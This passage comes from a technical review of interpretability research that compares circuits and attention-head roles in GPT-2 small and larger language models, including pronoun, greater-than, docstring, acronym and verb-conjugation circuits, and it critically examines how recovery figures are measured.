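| Mathwin and Corlouer | GPT-2 small | "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" | "That person" | Five heads with at least part of a role |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | "The nurse said that" | "The man said that" | Ten important heads per method, five of them shared |
| *GKnow* | Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B | "Mary is nice, isn't" | A subject of the opposite gender | Overlap between circuits, but no roles for single heads |
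| Trinley and colleagues | Ten instruction-tuned models | Two people with different pronouns | Changed pronouns or sentence order | Two kinds of copying heads |

A head number identifies a head only within one model, so only Chintam and colleagues, who studied the same model as Mathwin and Corlouer, could have found the same heads. The results of the other two studies can match Mathwin and Corlouer's only in the kinds of work that heads and MLPs do.

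### Three search methods on GPT-2 small

Chintam and colleagues built 5,083 sentences from 17 templates and 299 professions. GPT-2 small tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". To make contrasting sentences, they replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. This keeps a person as the subject but reverses the expected pronoun, much as Nanda had suggested.

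They searched for important heads in three ways. Causal mediation analysis patches heads one at a time and ranks them by how much the ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities changes. The second method was ACDC, with a threshold of 0.01. Their own method, DiffMask+, learns which heads to replace together to change the pronoun the most while disturbing the rest of the prediction the least.

Causal mediation analysis, ACDC and DiffMask+ shared five of their top ten heads when applied to the same model and set of prompts. The first two agreed more with each other than with DiffMask+, which had four heads that were on neither of the other lists. The researchers suggest that this is because DiffMask+ also has to leave other predictions unchanged.

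Most of the heads that Chintam and colleagues found were in the last four attention layers, which include 9.7 and 10.9. That is compatible with the pronoun circuit, but being in the same layers is weak evidence for particular heads. The results also don't count against 4.3 and 6.0. Those two heads act at "is", and Chintam and colleagues intervened only at the last position, so their search could not have found them in that role.

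The heads found depended on the prompts as well as the method. Chintam and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues had earlier found heads in the middle layers, using sentences where the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to. Chintam and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 small on gender-balanced text, changing only the heads they had found. On one test of bias, the share of stereotyped choices fell from 58% to between 55% and 56%, while retraining random heads made no difference. On another test, which links pronouns to occupations, the share fell only from 63% to 62%. The heads therefore matter beyond the original prompts, but probably not for every task that involves gender.

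### Names and stereotypes in larger models

*GKnow* includes the closest successor to the original task. It uses 30 tag-question templates, like "is nice, isn't" and "cooks very well, doesn't", and 20 first names from Mathwin and Corlouer. To make the contrasting prompts, it replaces each name with one of the opposite gender that has the same number of tokens.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model uses the same components for factual gender ("The sister is nice, isn't") and for stereotypes ("The nurse is nice, isn't"). They treated names as factual, though they acknowledged that a name can be a poor guide to a person's gender. They scored connections with a gradient-based method, then kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance on each task.

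In Llama, the pronoun circuits for names and stereotypes shared 60% of the components found in either one, but only 40% of the connections. The stereotype circuit recovered 97% of the model's performance on names, compared with 96% for the name circuit. The name circuit recovered 71% of the model's performance on stereotypes, compared with 89% for the stereotype circuit. The model seems to use many of the same parts for both tasks, plus some extra ones for stereotypes. Part of the difference could come from circuit size, because a larger circuit is more likely to contain the parts needed for another task.

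The roles of attention heads and MLPs varied between models. Among the connections shared by all the researchers' gender circuits, those in Llama's middle layers mostly involved attention heads, while those in Olmo's mostly ran between MLPs. Both models have 32 layers and are similar in size, and the researchers used the same tasks and search method for both. The large role of MLPs in GPT-2 small may therefore be partly specific to that model rather than required for predicting a pronoun.

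The study also looked at single neurons inside the MLPs and found one in Olmo's last layer that was important for pronouns whether the clue was a name, a noun such as "sister", an explicit mention of gender or a stereotype. Its output separates "she", "her" and "woman" from words such as "spokesman" and "handsome". This description is more specific than any given for MLPs 10 and 11 in GPT-2 small, and it shows that a late MLP can directly affect the choice of pronoun.

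Disabling neurons confirmed that facts and stereotypes are hard to separate. The researchers chose 50 neurons in Llama for their part in stereotyped predictions and set them to zero. The expected answer's share of the probability among three possible answers fell from 67.7% to 47.0% on stereotyped prompts and from 91.5% to 79.9% on factual ones. Labeling these "gender bias neurons" would have been wrong, although a test on stereotypes alone would have seemed to support it.

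### Several mechanisms for one pronoun

Mathwin and Corlouer's prompts mention one person and contain no earlier pronoun. Trinley and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the model must keep using the pronoun the text has given someone. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day" and a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". The model must then choose the technician's pronoun in the next sentence.

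The researchers proposed three mechanisms, each of which gives a different answer here:

- Group binding links the technician to the pronoun in the text and gives "they".
- Recency repeats the last pronoun and gives "she".
- Stereotype relies on the occupation and gives "he".

They looked for each mechanism with Boundless Distributed Alignment Search. This method learns a set of directions in the residual stream, replaces the part of the stream along those directions with values from another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. They ran full searches on six models and found directions for all three mechanisms in each, but some directions worked much better than others. The directions for group binding and stereotype overlapped considerably, while those for recency were more distinct.

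They then combined the mechanisms in a simple formula for ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. If g, r and s are the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict, the score for a pronoun a is

score(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. In the example, "they" gets only the first term, "she" only the second and "he" only the third. When two mechanisms predict the same pronoun, the formula adds their weights.

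The mixture accounts for 91–99.5% of model behaviour, according to the paper. This figure measures how similar the formula's predicted probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" are to the model's actual probabilities, with 1 meaning identical. It is not the percentage of cases in which the formula predicts the model's choice, or in which the model is right.

Simpler formulas also score highly on this scale. With stereotype alone, the similarity was between 0.87 and 0.99. For OLMo-1B, it was 0.991, compared with 0.995 for all three mechanisms. Removing group binding often made little difference and sometimes improved the result. The mixture is good evidence that recency and stereotype help to describe these models, but weaker evidence that all three mechanisms are needed in every model.

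Prompts in the original pronoun task, such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", contain no pronoun for recency to repeat or group binding to retrieve. The model can rely only on what it has learned about the name, which is closest to the stereotype mechanism. The heads in Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit could have different effects, or none, when the prompt includes Dave's pronoun.

Trinley and colleagues also searched six of the models for heads that retrieve a person's pronoun as part of a unit with the occupation and for heads that repeat a pronoun from the text, using a different set of examples for each kind. They then zeroed the heads' outputs at the last position, one after another, and tested the models on 50 new examples for each kind.

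In some models, a few heads of the first kind had a large effect. Disabling 11 of them in OLMo-1B cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, and disabling 29 in Qwen-7B cut it from 88% to 30%. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points in each model. But in Llama-8B, disabling 11 selected heads lowered accuracy by 4 points, the same as disabling random ones. So not every model has a small group of heads with this role.

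The researchers describe repetition as the work of many heads with small effects. OLMo-1B fits that description. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after they disabled 72 heads, and disabling random heads lowered it by 22 points. Qwen-7B fits less well, because disabling a single head raised its accuracy from 46% to 90%. This suggests that the head had been pushing the model towards the wrong person's pronoun.

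## Whether heads keep their roles on other text

Researchers usually assign a head's role using a single prompt template, so the role may describe the template as much as the head. Hanna and colleagues checked this for the greater-than circuit by giving GPT-2 small other prompts that end just before a two-digit number. Other researchers have found several of the same heads while studying weekdays, number sequences and repeated text. The circuit as a whole carries over fairly well to similar prompts, but one role no longer describes all seven of its heads.

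### The greater-than circuit on other prompts

Hanna and colleagues repeated their path patching on the new prompts. When the results resembled the original circuit, they disabled every connection outside that circuit and measured how much performance the circuit recovered.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years | 98.8% recovery |
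| "The price of that gem ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Higher numbers | 88.9% recovery |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Higher numbers | 67.8% recovery |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% recovery |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% recovery |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Numbers on both sides of YY | Other components |
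| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | Often one more than the last number | Other components |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself | Other components |

An appendix to the paper gives the second figure as more than 90%, but by either figure the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on both rewordings.

On the rising number sequence, MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which relied on heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three components raised the recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%. The list of seven heads therefore depends partly on the "lasted from" sentence, and a different template would have given nine.

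Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found independent evidence that head 7.11 helps with sequences. They studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months, using prompts such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." From the last token, 7.11 attends more to recent members of the sequence than to earlier ones. Removing it from the circuit lowered performance by 42% to 45% on all three tasks. Its attention pattern also partly resembles that of a previous-token head, so it may have a second function.

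The greater-than circuit also produces wrong answers on some prompts. When a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the right answer is a year before YY, but the model uses the same circuit and predicts later years. Patching parts of the circuit improved the model's answers. Something other than a correct reading of the sentence therefore activates the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues found the same thing with random sequences of four-digit numbers from one century, where any ending is possible. After a short sequence, GPT-2 small mostly predicted numbers above the last one. This preference faded as the sequences grew, and with 20 numbers, about half the predictions were below the last one. The greater-than circuit was responsible here too.

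The model also does not use the circuit on some prompts where it would help. After "17YY is smaller than 17", the model always repeats YY, although the circuit normally produces a number above YY, which would be correct here.

Like the original tests, these experiments treat the heads as a group, so they can't show whether each head still does the same thing.

### Induction as an explanation for the start-year heads

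Repetition in the greater-than prompt could explain much of this behaviour. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the token "17" occurs twice, and "32" follows its first occurrence. An induction head at the last position would attend to "32" and raise its logit. This matches the role Hanna and colleagues gave the heads they studied, but a head could do it without detecting that 32 is a year or that the sentence calls for a comparison.

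This explanation is an inference from other researchers' studies of the same heads on other text. Hanna and colleagues do not describe the heads this way.

| Greater-than head | What it does on other text |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | Induction, especially after a repeated passage of two or more tokens |
| 5.5 | Induction on IOI and on random tokens, mostly after shorter repeats |
| 6.9 | Induction on IOI and on random tokens; copies the given day on weekday prompts |
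| 7.10 | Copies the given day on weekday prompts |
| 8.8 | Seems to help on weekday prompts, in a way nobody has described |
| 8.11 | No role in the studies discussed here |
| 9.1 | Favours the next day, month or number |

Of these heads, Wang and colleagues list only 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads. The evidence that 5.1 is also one comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of why models have so many induction heads that seem redundant. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks a vector into a few features from a large learned set. The researchers looked at the ten features most closely tied to each of the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. For 5.1, they found features that activate only when at least two tokens in a row repeat, as when "AB" recurs after "ABC" and the model should continue with "C". Head 5.5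 mainly handles shorter matches.

Both kinds of induction would work on the greater-than prompt, because the whole phrase "the year 17" occurs twice. But if the two heads respond to different amounts of repeated text, they find the start year in different ways. A prompt that repeats only "17" might then activate one much more than the other.

The evidence for 7.10 is less direct. Gould, Ho and colleagues studied prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*. They applied the logit lens to every head and found that 6.9 and 7.10 favour the day in the prompt, with average probabilities of 81% and 41%. They call this copying, but an induction head would do the same, because the prompt ends in "is" and the token after the first "is" is "Monday". Head 6.9 is a known induction head and 7.10 behaves like it here, so induction plausibly describes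 both.

Induction would also explain the circuit's mistakes. The sentence about a war that "ended" and then "started" repeats "in the year 17", as the correct version does. An induction head would attend to YY in both, and the later MLPs would then make higher numbers more likely regardless of which event came first.

Repetition alone doesn't explain which heads and MLPs affect the answer. The descending sequence that ends "1701, 16YY, 16" also repeats its last token, yet the model uses other components there. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model repeats YY, as induction alone would suggest, but Hanna and colleagues report that it does so without the greater-than heads. GPT-2's tokenizer may be part of the reason, since it treats "17" at the start of a text and "17" after a space as different tokens, but that would not explain the descending sequence.

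A prompt with a decoy number would test the idea more directly, such as "In room 1755 she read that the war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A head that attends to whatever followed "17" should divide its attention between "55" and "32", whereas a head that picks out the start year should attend only to "32". Head 5.1 might attend only to "32" for another reason, because "the year 17" comes before "32" but not before "55". Changing the decoy to "the year 1755" would remove this difference.

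### Head 9.1 as a successor head

Head 9.1 differed from the other heads in the greater-than circuit in its strong direct effect on the logits. The weekday study by Gould and colleagues gives a likely reason. Of all 144 heads, 9.1 was the only one whose output favoured the correct next day over the other six days on every prompt. On a similar task with months, it was the only head to get at least 11 of the 12 right.

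The researchers also tested numbers, which the full model handled badly. They cut the model down to a few components and forced head 9.1 to attend to the number in the prompt. The reduced model then got the next number right for 83 of the first 100. This shows what the head can do with the right input, but not that the head does this in normal use.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turned this observation into a definition. They took eight lists of tokens with a natural order, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. For each token t, they calculated what a head would add to the logits if it attended only to t:

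scores(t) = W_U · W_O · W_V · MLP₀(E(t))

Here E(t) is the token's embedding, MLP₀ is the first MLP, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and W_U is the model's output matrix. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets the highest score among the days. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens. The researchers found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models.

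This test examines what the head writes but not where it attends, which depends on the rest of the prompt. On the weekday prompts, head 9.1 gave only 21% of its attention to the day and most of the rest to the marker at the start of the text. When the researchers strengthened the direction for "tomorrow" in the residual stream, the head's attention to the day rose to 59%, and when they subtracted the same amount, it fell to 3%. Context therefore controls how strongly the head performs its role.

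Lan and colleagues independently reached a similar view of 9.1. The head had a successor score of about 87% on numerals from 1 to 97. From the last token, it attends mostly to the latest member of the sequence, and removing it from the circuit reduced performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the task. But on most of their prompts, the logit lens showed the right answer only after MLP 9, and removing that MLP reduced performance by more than 90%. They suggest that MLP 9 does most of the incrementing, while 9.1 may strengthen the answer or act as a backup.

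If 9.1 also increments the start year on greater-than prompts, its role differs from that of the other six heads. When the start year is 41, a head that increments it promotes the correct answer "42", whereas a head that copies it promotes a wrong answer. Incrementing would explain why 9.1 affects the logits directly, which the published role doesn't explain.

Successor heads also tend to favour numbers above the successor over numbers below it. Gould and colleagues examined this bias most closely in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model. If head 9.1 shares the bias, it may perform a rough version of greater-than by itself. That would mean correcting the account in which attention heads only carry the start year and the MLPs do all the comparing.

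Hanna and colleagues did not publish 9.1's output separately. In a logit-lens plot on their prompts, a peak at the start year would show that 9.1 keeps its original role, and a peak one year later would show that it is a successor head here as well. Until someone reports that plot, it would be reasonable to leave 9.1 out of the class. On weekday prompts, 6.9 favours the given day and 9.1 the next one, so these two heads can write different things in the same context.

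The label "successor head" may also be too narrow. Gould and colleagues took the head in Pythia-1.4B with the highest successor score, 12.0, and looked for the places in 128 passages of ordinary text where it improved the prediction. In one version of the experiment, they divided the total improvement as follows.

| Behaviour of head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Next item in an ordered list, such as "15" after "14" | 33% |
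| Acronyms, such as "OSD" when the head attends to "Defense" | 11% |
| Repeating an earlier token | 11% |
| A later item that is not the next one, such as "third" after "first" | 10% |

The remaining third fits none of these descriptions. The categories are loose, because a case counts as succession if any of the five tokens that receive the most attention comes just before the right answer in its list. Still, incrementing and forming acronyms are so different that no single short description probably covers both. Because the result concerns a head in another model, it gives a reason to check head 9.1 for other roles but isn't evidence that it has them.

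### Head 1.4 on ordinary text

In the docstring circuit, head 1.4 acts as both a fuzzy previous-token head and an induction head. Researchers who followed up on that finding sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code, and recorded about 5 million rows of the head's attention. Each row shows how one position divides its attention among itself and the positions before it.

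They defined a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to one only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. The second most common was inactivity, where the head attends only to the markers at the start and end of a text. Some rows mixed attention to recent tokens with induction. A large share of rows fitted no definition, although many of these looked regular on inspection.

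About 87% of the rows at a new line followed by three or seven spaces remained unclassified. In many of them, the head attended from an indented line to an earlier, more deeply indented line. Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together, so this behaviour could help the model track a program's structure. The current token did not determine the behaviour, which agrees with the docstring researchers' finding that head 1.4 also responds to the tokens around it.

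To test whether these behaviours matter, the researchers wrote prompts to bring out three of them, then forced the head to attend only to the start marker at one position at a time. The table gives the results for the position where each behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
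| Attention to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attention to the previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions had little effect. This is strong evidence that the model depends on all three behaviours, because the intervention changed only where one head attended from one position. However, the researchers used prompts designed for these tests and measured accuracy and probability, not the model's average loss on its training data. The results therefore show how much each behaviour matters where it occurs, but not how much it contributes to predicting text in general.

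Both docstring behaviours also appear in ordinary text, which gives the two proposed roles some support. The idea that head 1.4 simply finds the most recent argument name is less well supported, because it does not explain the attention between indented lines. The researchers suspect that one head serves many purposes because this saves parameters, but they made little progress in explaining how the head switches between them.

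### Surveys of many heads

Head 1.4 belongs to a model with only four layers, so it might have to do more jobs than a head in a larger model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from GPT-2 small, head 10.2. The researchers built two sets of artificial prompts, one where the model has to copy a digit (such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8") and one where it has to complete a web address. In both cases, disabling head 10.2 had a large effect on the model's loss compared with disabling the other heads in layer 10.

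On IOI, head 10.2 is a backup name mover that copies both names. Copying names and copying digits could be the same operation on different text, so counting them as two roles might exaggerate how varied the head is. The researchers regard digit copying and web addresses as unrelated tasks, but an effect on the loss shows only that the head helps with both. Showing that it does two different things would require comparing what it reads and writes in each case.

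In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe every head in four models. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a short Python program to predict the attention pattern from the text alone. The 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 to produce.

To measure how well a program fits, they compared its predicted attention Â with the real attention A over all pairs of positions:

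fit = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

A perfect program scores 1. The researchers then chose the best program in the library for each head, even if Claude had written it for a different head. The main text reports an average fit of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, was harder to describe.

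For nearly 96% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. Many heads may behave alike, or the programs may capture only the most common pattern and miss what distinguishes one head from another. Many of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token, where many heads put their attention when their function doesn't apply to the text.

A program can fit a head's attention well and still miss what the head does. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the word it needs. A program that always chooses the first token scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%, about the same as the average for GPT-2 small. Head 9.1 divides its attention in much this way on the weekday prompts, and the 21% it gives to the day is the part that helps produce the answer. Averaging over whole stories makes the problem worse, because a head may be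 active at only a few positions.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the heads that had the best fit. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs from a different category raised it by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5% to 10% of heads.

Deleting the heads is a more useful comparison. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, removing heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did. In TinyLlama, both did equally little harm until they affected about a quarter of the heads. The researchers conclude that the first heads they replaced were mostly ones the model could do without.

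They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and could replace 30% to 40% of heads with programs without a significant loss. They argue from this that the programs "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. This is hard to accept for GPT-2 small, because removing heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half the heads were gone. The scores are therefore poor evidence that the programs describe what those heads do.

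The programs also replace only the attention pattern, so even a perfect one would leave out what the head writes and which later component uses it. Programs for heads 6.9 and 9.1 could both correctly place attention on "Monday" without showing that one head's output favours "Monday" and the other's favours "Tuesday".

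## Which tasks give uniform head classes and which give mixed ones

The greater-than heads share one role, while the docstring heads have six. The difference in task may explain this, but the circuits also differ in the model, the search method and how closely researchers examined individual heads.

### The four circuits side by side

| | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
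| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Four layers, no MLPs | GPT-2 small |
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 7, or 10 with the early heads | 8 | 5 described, others unnamed |
| Named roles | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2, and a loose label for 0.4 |
| Largest class | 8 backup name movers | 7 start-year heads | 3 fuzzy previous-token heads | 2 heads |
| Heads with two roles | None reported | None reported | 1.4 | None reported |
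| Important heads without a role | None reported | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.0, 0.1, 1.0, 2.2 and 2.3 | Any outside the five |
| Recovery | 87% | 89.5% | 75% (42% against 56%) | About 65% |
| Metric for recovery | Logit difference | Probability difference | Share of right answers | Score on the pronoun task |

The largest head classes in the IOI and docstring circuits are mixed. Only greater-than has a large class that is uniform, as far as published tests show.

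### Why the recovery figures cannot be ranked

A recovery figure depends on which score counts as no performance at all. With that score as the floor, the calculation is

recovery = (circuit's score − floor) / (full model's score − floor)

On greater-than, the circuit scored 72.7% and the full model 81.7%. How much of the full model's performance the circuit recovers depends on the score chosen as the floor. With a floor of zero, recovery is 89%. With a floor of about 65%, which a model would score if it ignored the start year and always answered 82, recovery is only 46%. With a floor of −36.6%, the score when the circuit itself received the 01 prompts, recovery is 92%.

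The tests also used different replacement values. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the IOI circuit with their averages, while the greater-than and docstring tests used outputs from contrast prompts, which are harder for the circuit to overcome.

Researchers also disabled different units. Hanna and colleagues tested individual connections, while *Docstring official* points out that the docstring figure comes from patching whole heads. The choice of unit matters a good deal. The eight docstring heads reach three-quarters of the model's accuracy in the original test, but in the test by Conmy and colleagues they had a mean logit difference of −0.62, so their recovery on that metric would be negative.

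So the pronoun circuit's 65% could reflect a better or worse account than the 89.5% for greater-than. A fair ranking would need the same metric, kind of replacement and kind of unit for all four circuits.

### The four checks applied to each circuit

| Check | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every important head have a role? | Yes, but the backup class collects leftovers | Mostly | No | No |
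| Does each head have only one role? | No exception reported | No exception reported | No, 1.4 has two | Not tested |
| Are the members interchangeable? | The name movers largely are, the backup name movers are not | Not tested head by head; 9.1 probably differs | Plausible only for 3.0 and 3.6 | Not tested |
| Does the role hold on other text? | For some heads | For the group, on similar prompts | Both roles of 1.4 do, alongside others | Not tested |

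The docstring circuit fails more of these checks than the greater-than circuit, partly because its researchers ran more of them. For example, Heimersheim and Janiak used both noising and denoising, whereas the greater-than search used only noising, which can miss heads that replace each other. The gendered-pronoun circuit fails very few checks because nobody has tried most of them on it.

Hanna and colleagues ran one experiment relevant to the third check, testing other circuits of similar size and location that shared some components with the original. Performance was very low if a circuit contained none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs. If at least one path through a head and an MLP remained, performance improved with each additional shared component, and the MLPs made the biggest difference. This suggests that each head adds something and that no single one is essential,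 but it doesn't show that they all add the same thing.

### The pattern in the four cases

The cases suggest that the number of roles depends on how many separate transfers of information a circuit makes between token positions. Each transfer has its own source and destination, so it needs its own description. If one transfer depends on another's result, a head in a later layer has to make it.

| Circuit | Transfers between positions | Heads that make them | Average heads per transfer |
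|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 1: start year to the end | 7 | 7 |
| Gendered pronouns | 2: name to "is", "is" to the end | 4 | 2 |
| IOI | 5: three to find the repeated name, one to pass on the signal, one to copy the answer | 16 | 3.2 |
| Docstring | 5: two to link "files" with "size", two to bring "size" to the last token, one to copy the answer | 5, with 1.4 used twice | 1.2 |

The table leaves out heads that only adjust or oppose the result, such as the negative name movers. It also leaves out the three early greater-than heads, because nobody has described what they read.

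In the greater-than task, the attention heads only have to retrieve one item, and the late MLPs do the comparison. Many heads can retrieve it independently because their outputs add up in the residual stream, so they form one large class.

In the docstring task, the model has to match an argument in one list with the same argument in another and then find its neighbour. Heads 1.4, 2.0 and 3.0 cannot all have the same role, because each depends on the output of an earlier head. The circuit therefore has many roles, with one or two heads in each. IOI also has several steps and several roles.

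The pronoun task requires the model to look up a property of a word. Much of the computation happens in MLPs at the name, at "is" and at the last token, and the heads carry partial results between these positions. These results are hard to label because a half-processed name may not correspond to any vocabulary token. A start year does correspond to one, so the logit lens can display it.

The pattern predicts the number of roles better than the size of the classes. IOI and docstrings both need five transfers, but IOI uses almost three times as many heads per transfer. GPT-2 small has three times as many layers as the docstring model, so it has more heads available. The claim that multi-step tasks give classes of one or two heads may therefore be true only of small models like the docstring model.

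### Rival explanations

The heads in the greater-than circuit may look uniform because Hanna and colleagues were more interested in the MLPs. After finding that MLP 9 depends on head 9.1, they could have searched for earlier components that work through 9.1. They skipped this step because they considered the heads a group with a different job from the MLPs. They could have missed an earlier head that affects where 9.1 attends, and so a second step in the circuit. Other studies also support this explanation, because they suggest that 9.1 writes the next year instead of the start year.

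To separate it from the task explanation, researchers could study the seven heads the way the docstring heads were studied, by plotting each head's output separately, disabling the heads one at a time and together, and tracing what affects each head's queries. If at least six heads still looked alike, the task explanation would remain plausible. Close study doesn't always show that a class is mixed. The three IOI name movers, for example, were tested individually for what they copy, and all three passed.

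The docstring circuit's mix of head classes may also come from the model it was found in. That model has no MLPs, so its heads must do jobs that MLPs might do elsewhere. For example, head 0.5 mainly transforms a token's embedding, a job largely done by MLPs 0 to 3 in the greater-than circuit. The model also has few heads, which could explain why head 1.4 does two jobs. However, the IOI circuit has seven head classes in a model with MLPs, so heads can have many roles even when MLPs are present.

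A three-layer model with MLPs can also do the docstring task. If its circuit had the same roles for linking "size" with "files", the task would be a better explanation than the architecture. If MLPs took over some of those roles, the architecture would matter more. Tracing the task in a larger model with more heads would show whether the classes grow.

The heads in the pronoun circuit may have loose labels because Mathwin and Corlouer had only a weekend to study them. The tests still missing for these heads are not difficult. Later studies of gender took longer but had other aims, so the fact that they didn't assign roles to single heads in this circuit is weak evidence that such roles don't exist. A fair comparison would require studying the pronoun heads as thoroughly as the IOI heads. If clear roles emerged, that would suggest the labels were loose because the heads had not been studied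 enough, rather than because of the task.

Any class looks uniform if the description is coarse enough. "Moves information to the last token" covers both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers on IOI, although they write different things and feed different components. The greater-than role is more specific, but it still leaves out how each head finds the year. The remedy is to describe every circuit at the same level of detail. Counting transfers by source and destination alone roughly does this, and greater-than still has one transfer where docstrings have five. Coarseness therefore doesn't explain the difference in the number of roles, though it could easily explain why the seven greater-than heads seem to be the same.

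### Three-letter acronyms

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies a task that combines fetching with some matching. Given "The Cane Knee Lender (", GPT-2 small should produce "C", "K" and "L" in turn. For each letter, it has to work out which word comes next and copy that word's capital letter to the end.

The researchers built 800 prompts from random nouns so that the model could not rely on memorised acronyms. They measured the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. The average was 2.22, so on a typical prompt the right letter is about nine times as probable as the most probable wrong letter.

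They used three kinds of contrast prompt, which changed the current word, the earlier words or the letters already written. Based on the results, they sorted eight heads into three groups.

| Job | Heads |
|---|---|
| Copy the current word's capital letter to the end (letter movers) | 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 |
| Pass the previous word's capital to the current word's capital | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 |
| Bring that information to the end | 5.8, and again 8.11 and 10.10 |

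Patching MLPs had no relevant effect. This makes sense for a copying task, and it means a fairly large class of fetching heads doesn't need to pass information to later MLPs.

The pattern predicts this circuit moderately well. The circuit has three transfers and three groups, averaging about three heads per transfer, much as on IOI. The main class is smaller and less uniform than on greater-than, because two of its four heads have a second role. This is also evidence that the docstring model's size and lack of MLPs don't fully explain the two roles of head 1.4, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and does have MLPs.

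The evidence for the letter movers is stronger for the group than for individual heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues passed capital letters through the heads' value and output matrices to see whether each letter raised its own logit. The effect was clear for all four heads together but only slight for 8.11 alone, although 8.11 was the most important head. A separate test showed that 8.11 raises the right letter's logit more when it attends to that letter more. The main text gives no such individual result for the other three heads.

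To learn how the letter movers choose a word, the researchers repeated the swapping experiment from the docstring study. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals hardly affected 8.11's attention. Swapping how much earlier heads attended to the start marker from those capitals had a much larger effect. Making both swaps changed the average prediction for the first letter to the third letter. The predictions of the second and third letters depended less on position information, because the letters already written also indicate the model's place in the sequence. Attention to the start marker is thus a source of position information in GPT-2 small, as it is in the four-layer docstring model.

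To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything else with its average and added the eight heads one by one. Head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to 2. With all eight heads, the circuit did slightly better than the full model. As with other circuits, this may be because the test left out heads that work against the answer. The researchers saw signs of such heads in the swapping experiment but did not study them.

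Six of the eight heads also belong to the IOI or greater-than circuit, where they often have a related function. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, 9.9 is a name mover there, and 8.11 fetches the start year in the greater-than circuit. Which heads form a class may therefore depend on the general-purpose heads a model already has and on what the task requires.

### Verb conjugation

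Choosing the right verb form is closer to the pronoun task, because the model must use a property of the subject. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2*, David Africa tested whether GPT-2 small continues "Alice" with "walks" and "Alice and Bob" with "walk". He varied six features of the prompt, such as tense and negation, and used 100 examples for each combination, or 6,400 in all.

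He ranked the heads by their effect when patched, then added them one at a time and kept those that improved accuracy. This gave 12 heads for the simplest prompts, and he then added more for each harder setting. In the last column below, 50% is the floor because the model chooses between two verb forms.

| Setting | Heads | Circuit's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Recovery above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
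| Simplest | 12 | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% | 8% |
| Negation | 29 | 53% | 91% | 7% |
| Pronoun as subject | 22 | 57% | 88% | 18% |
| Past tense | 55 | 63% | 86% | 36% |
| Introductory word | 82 | 78% | 91% | 68% |
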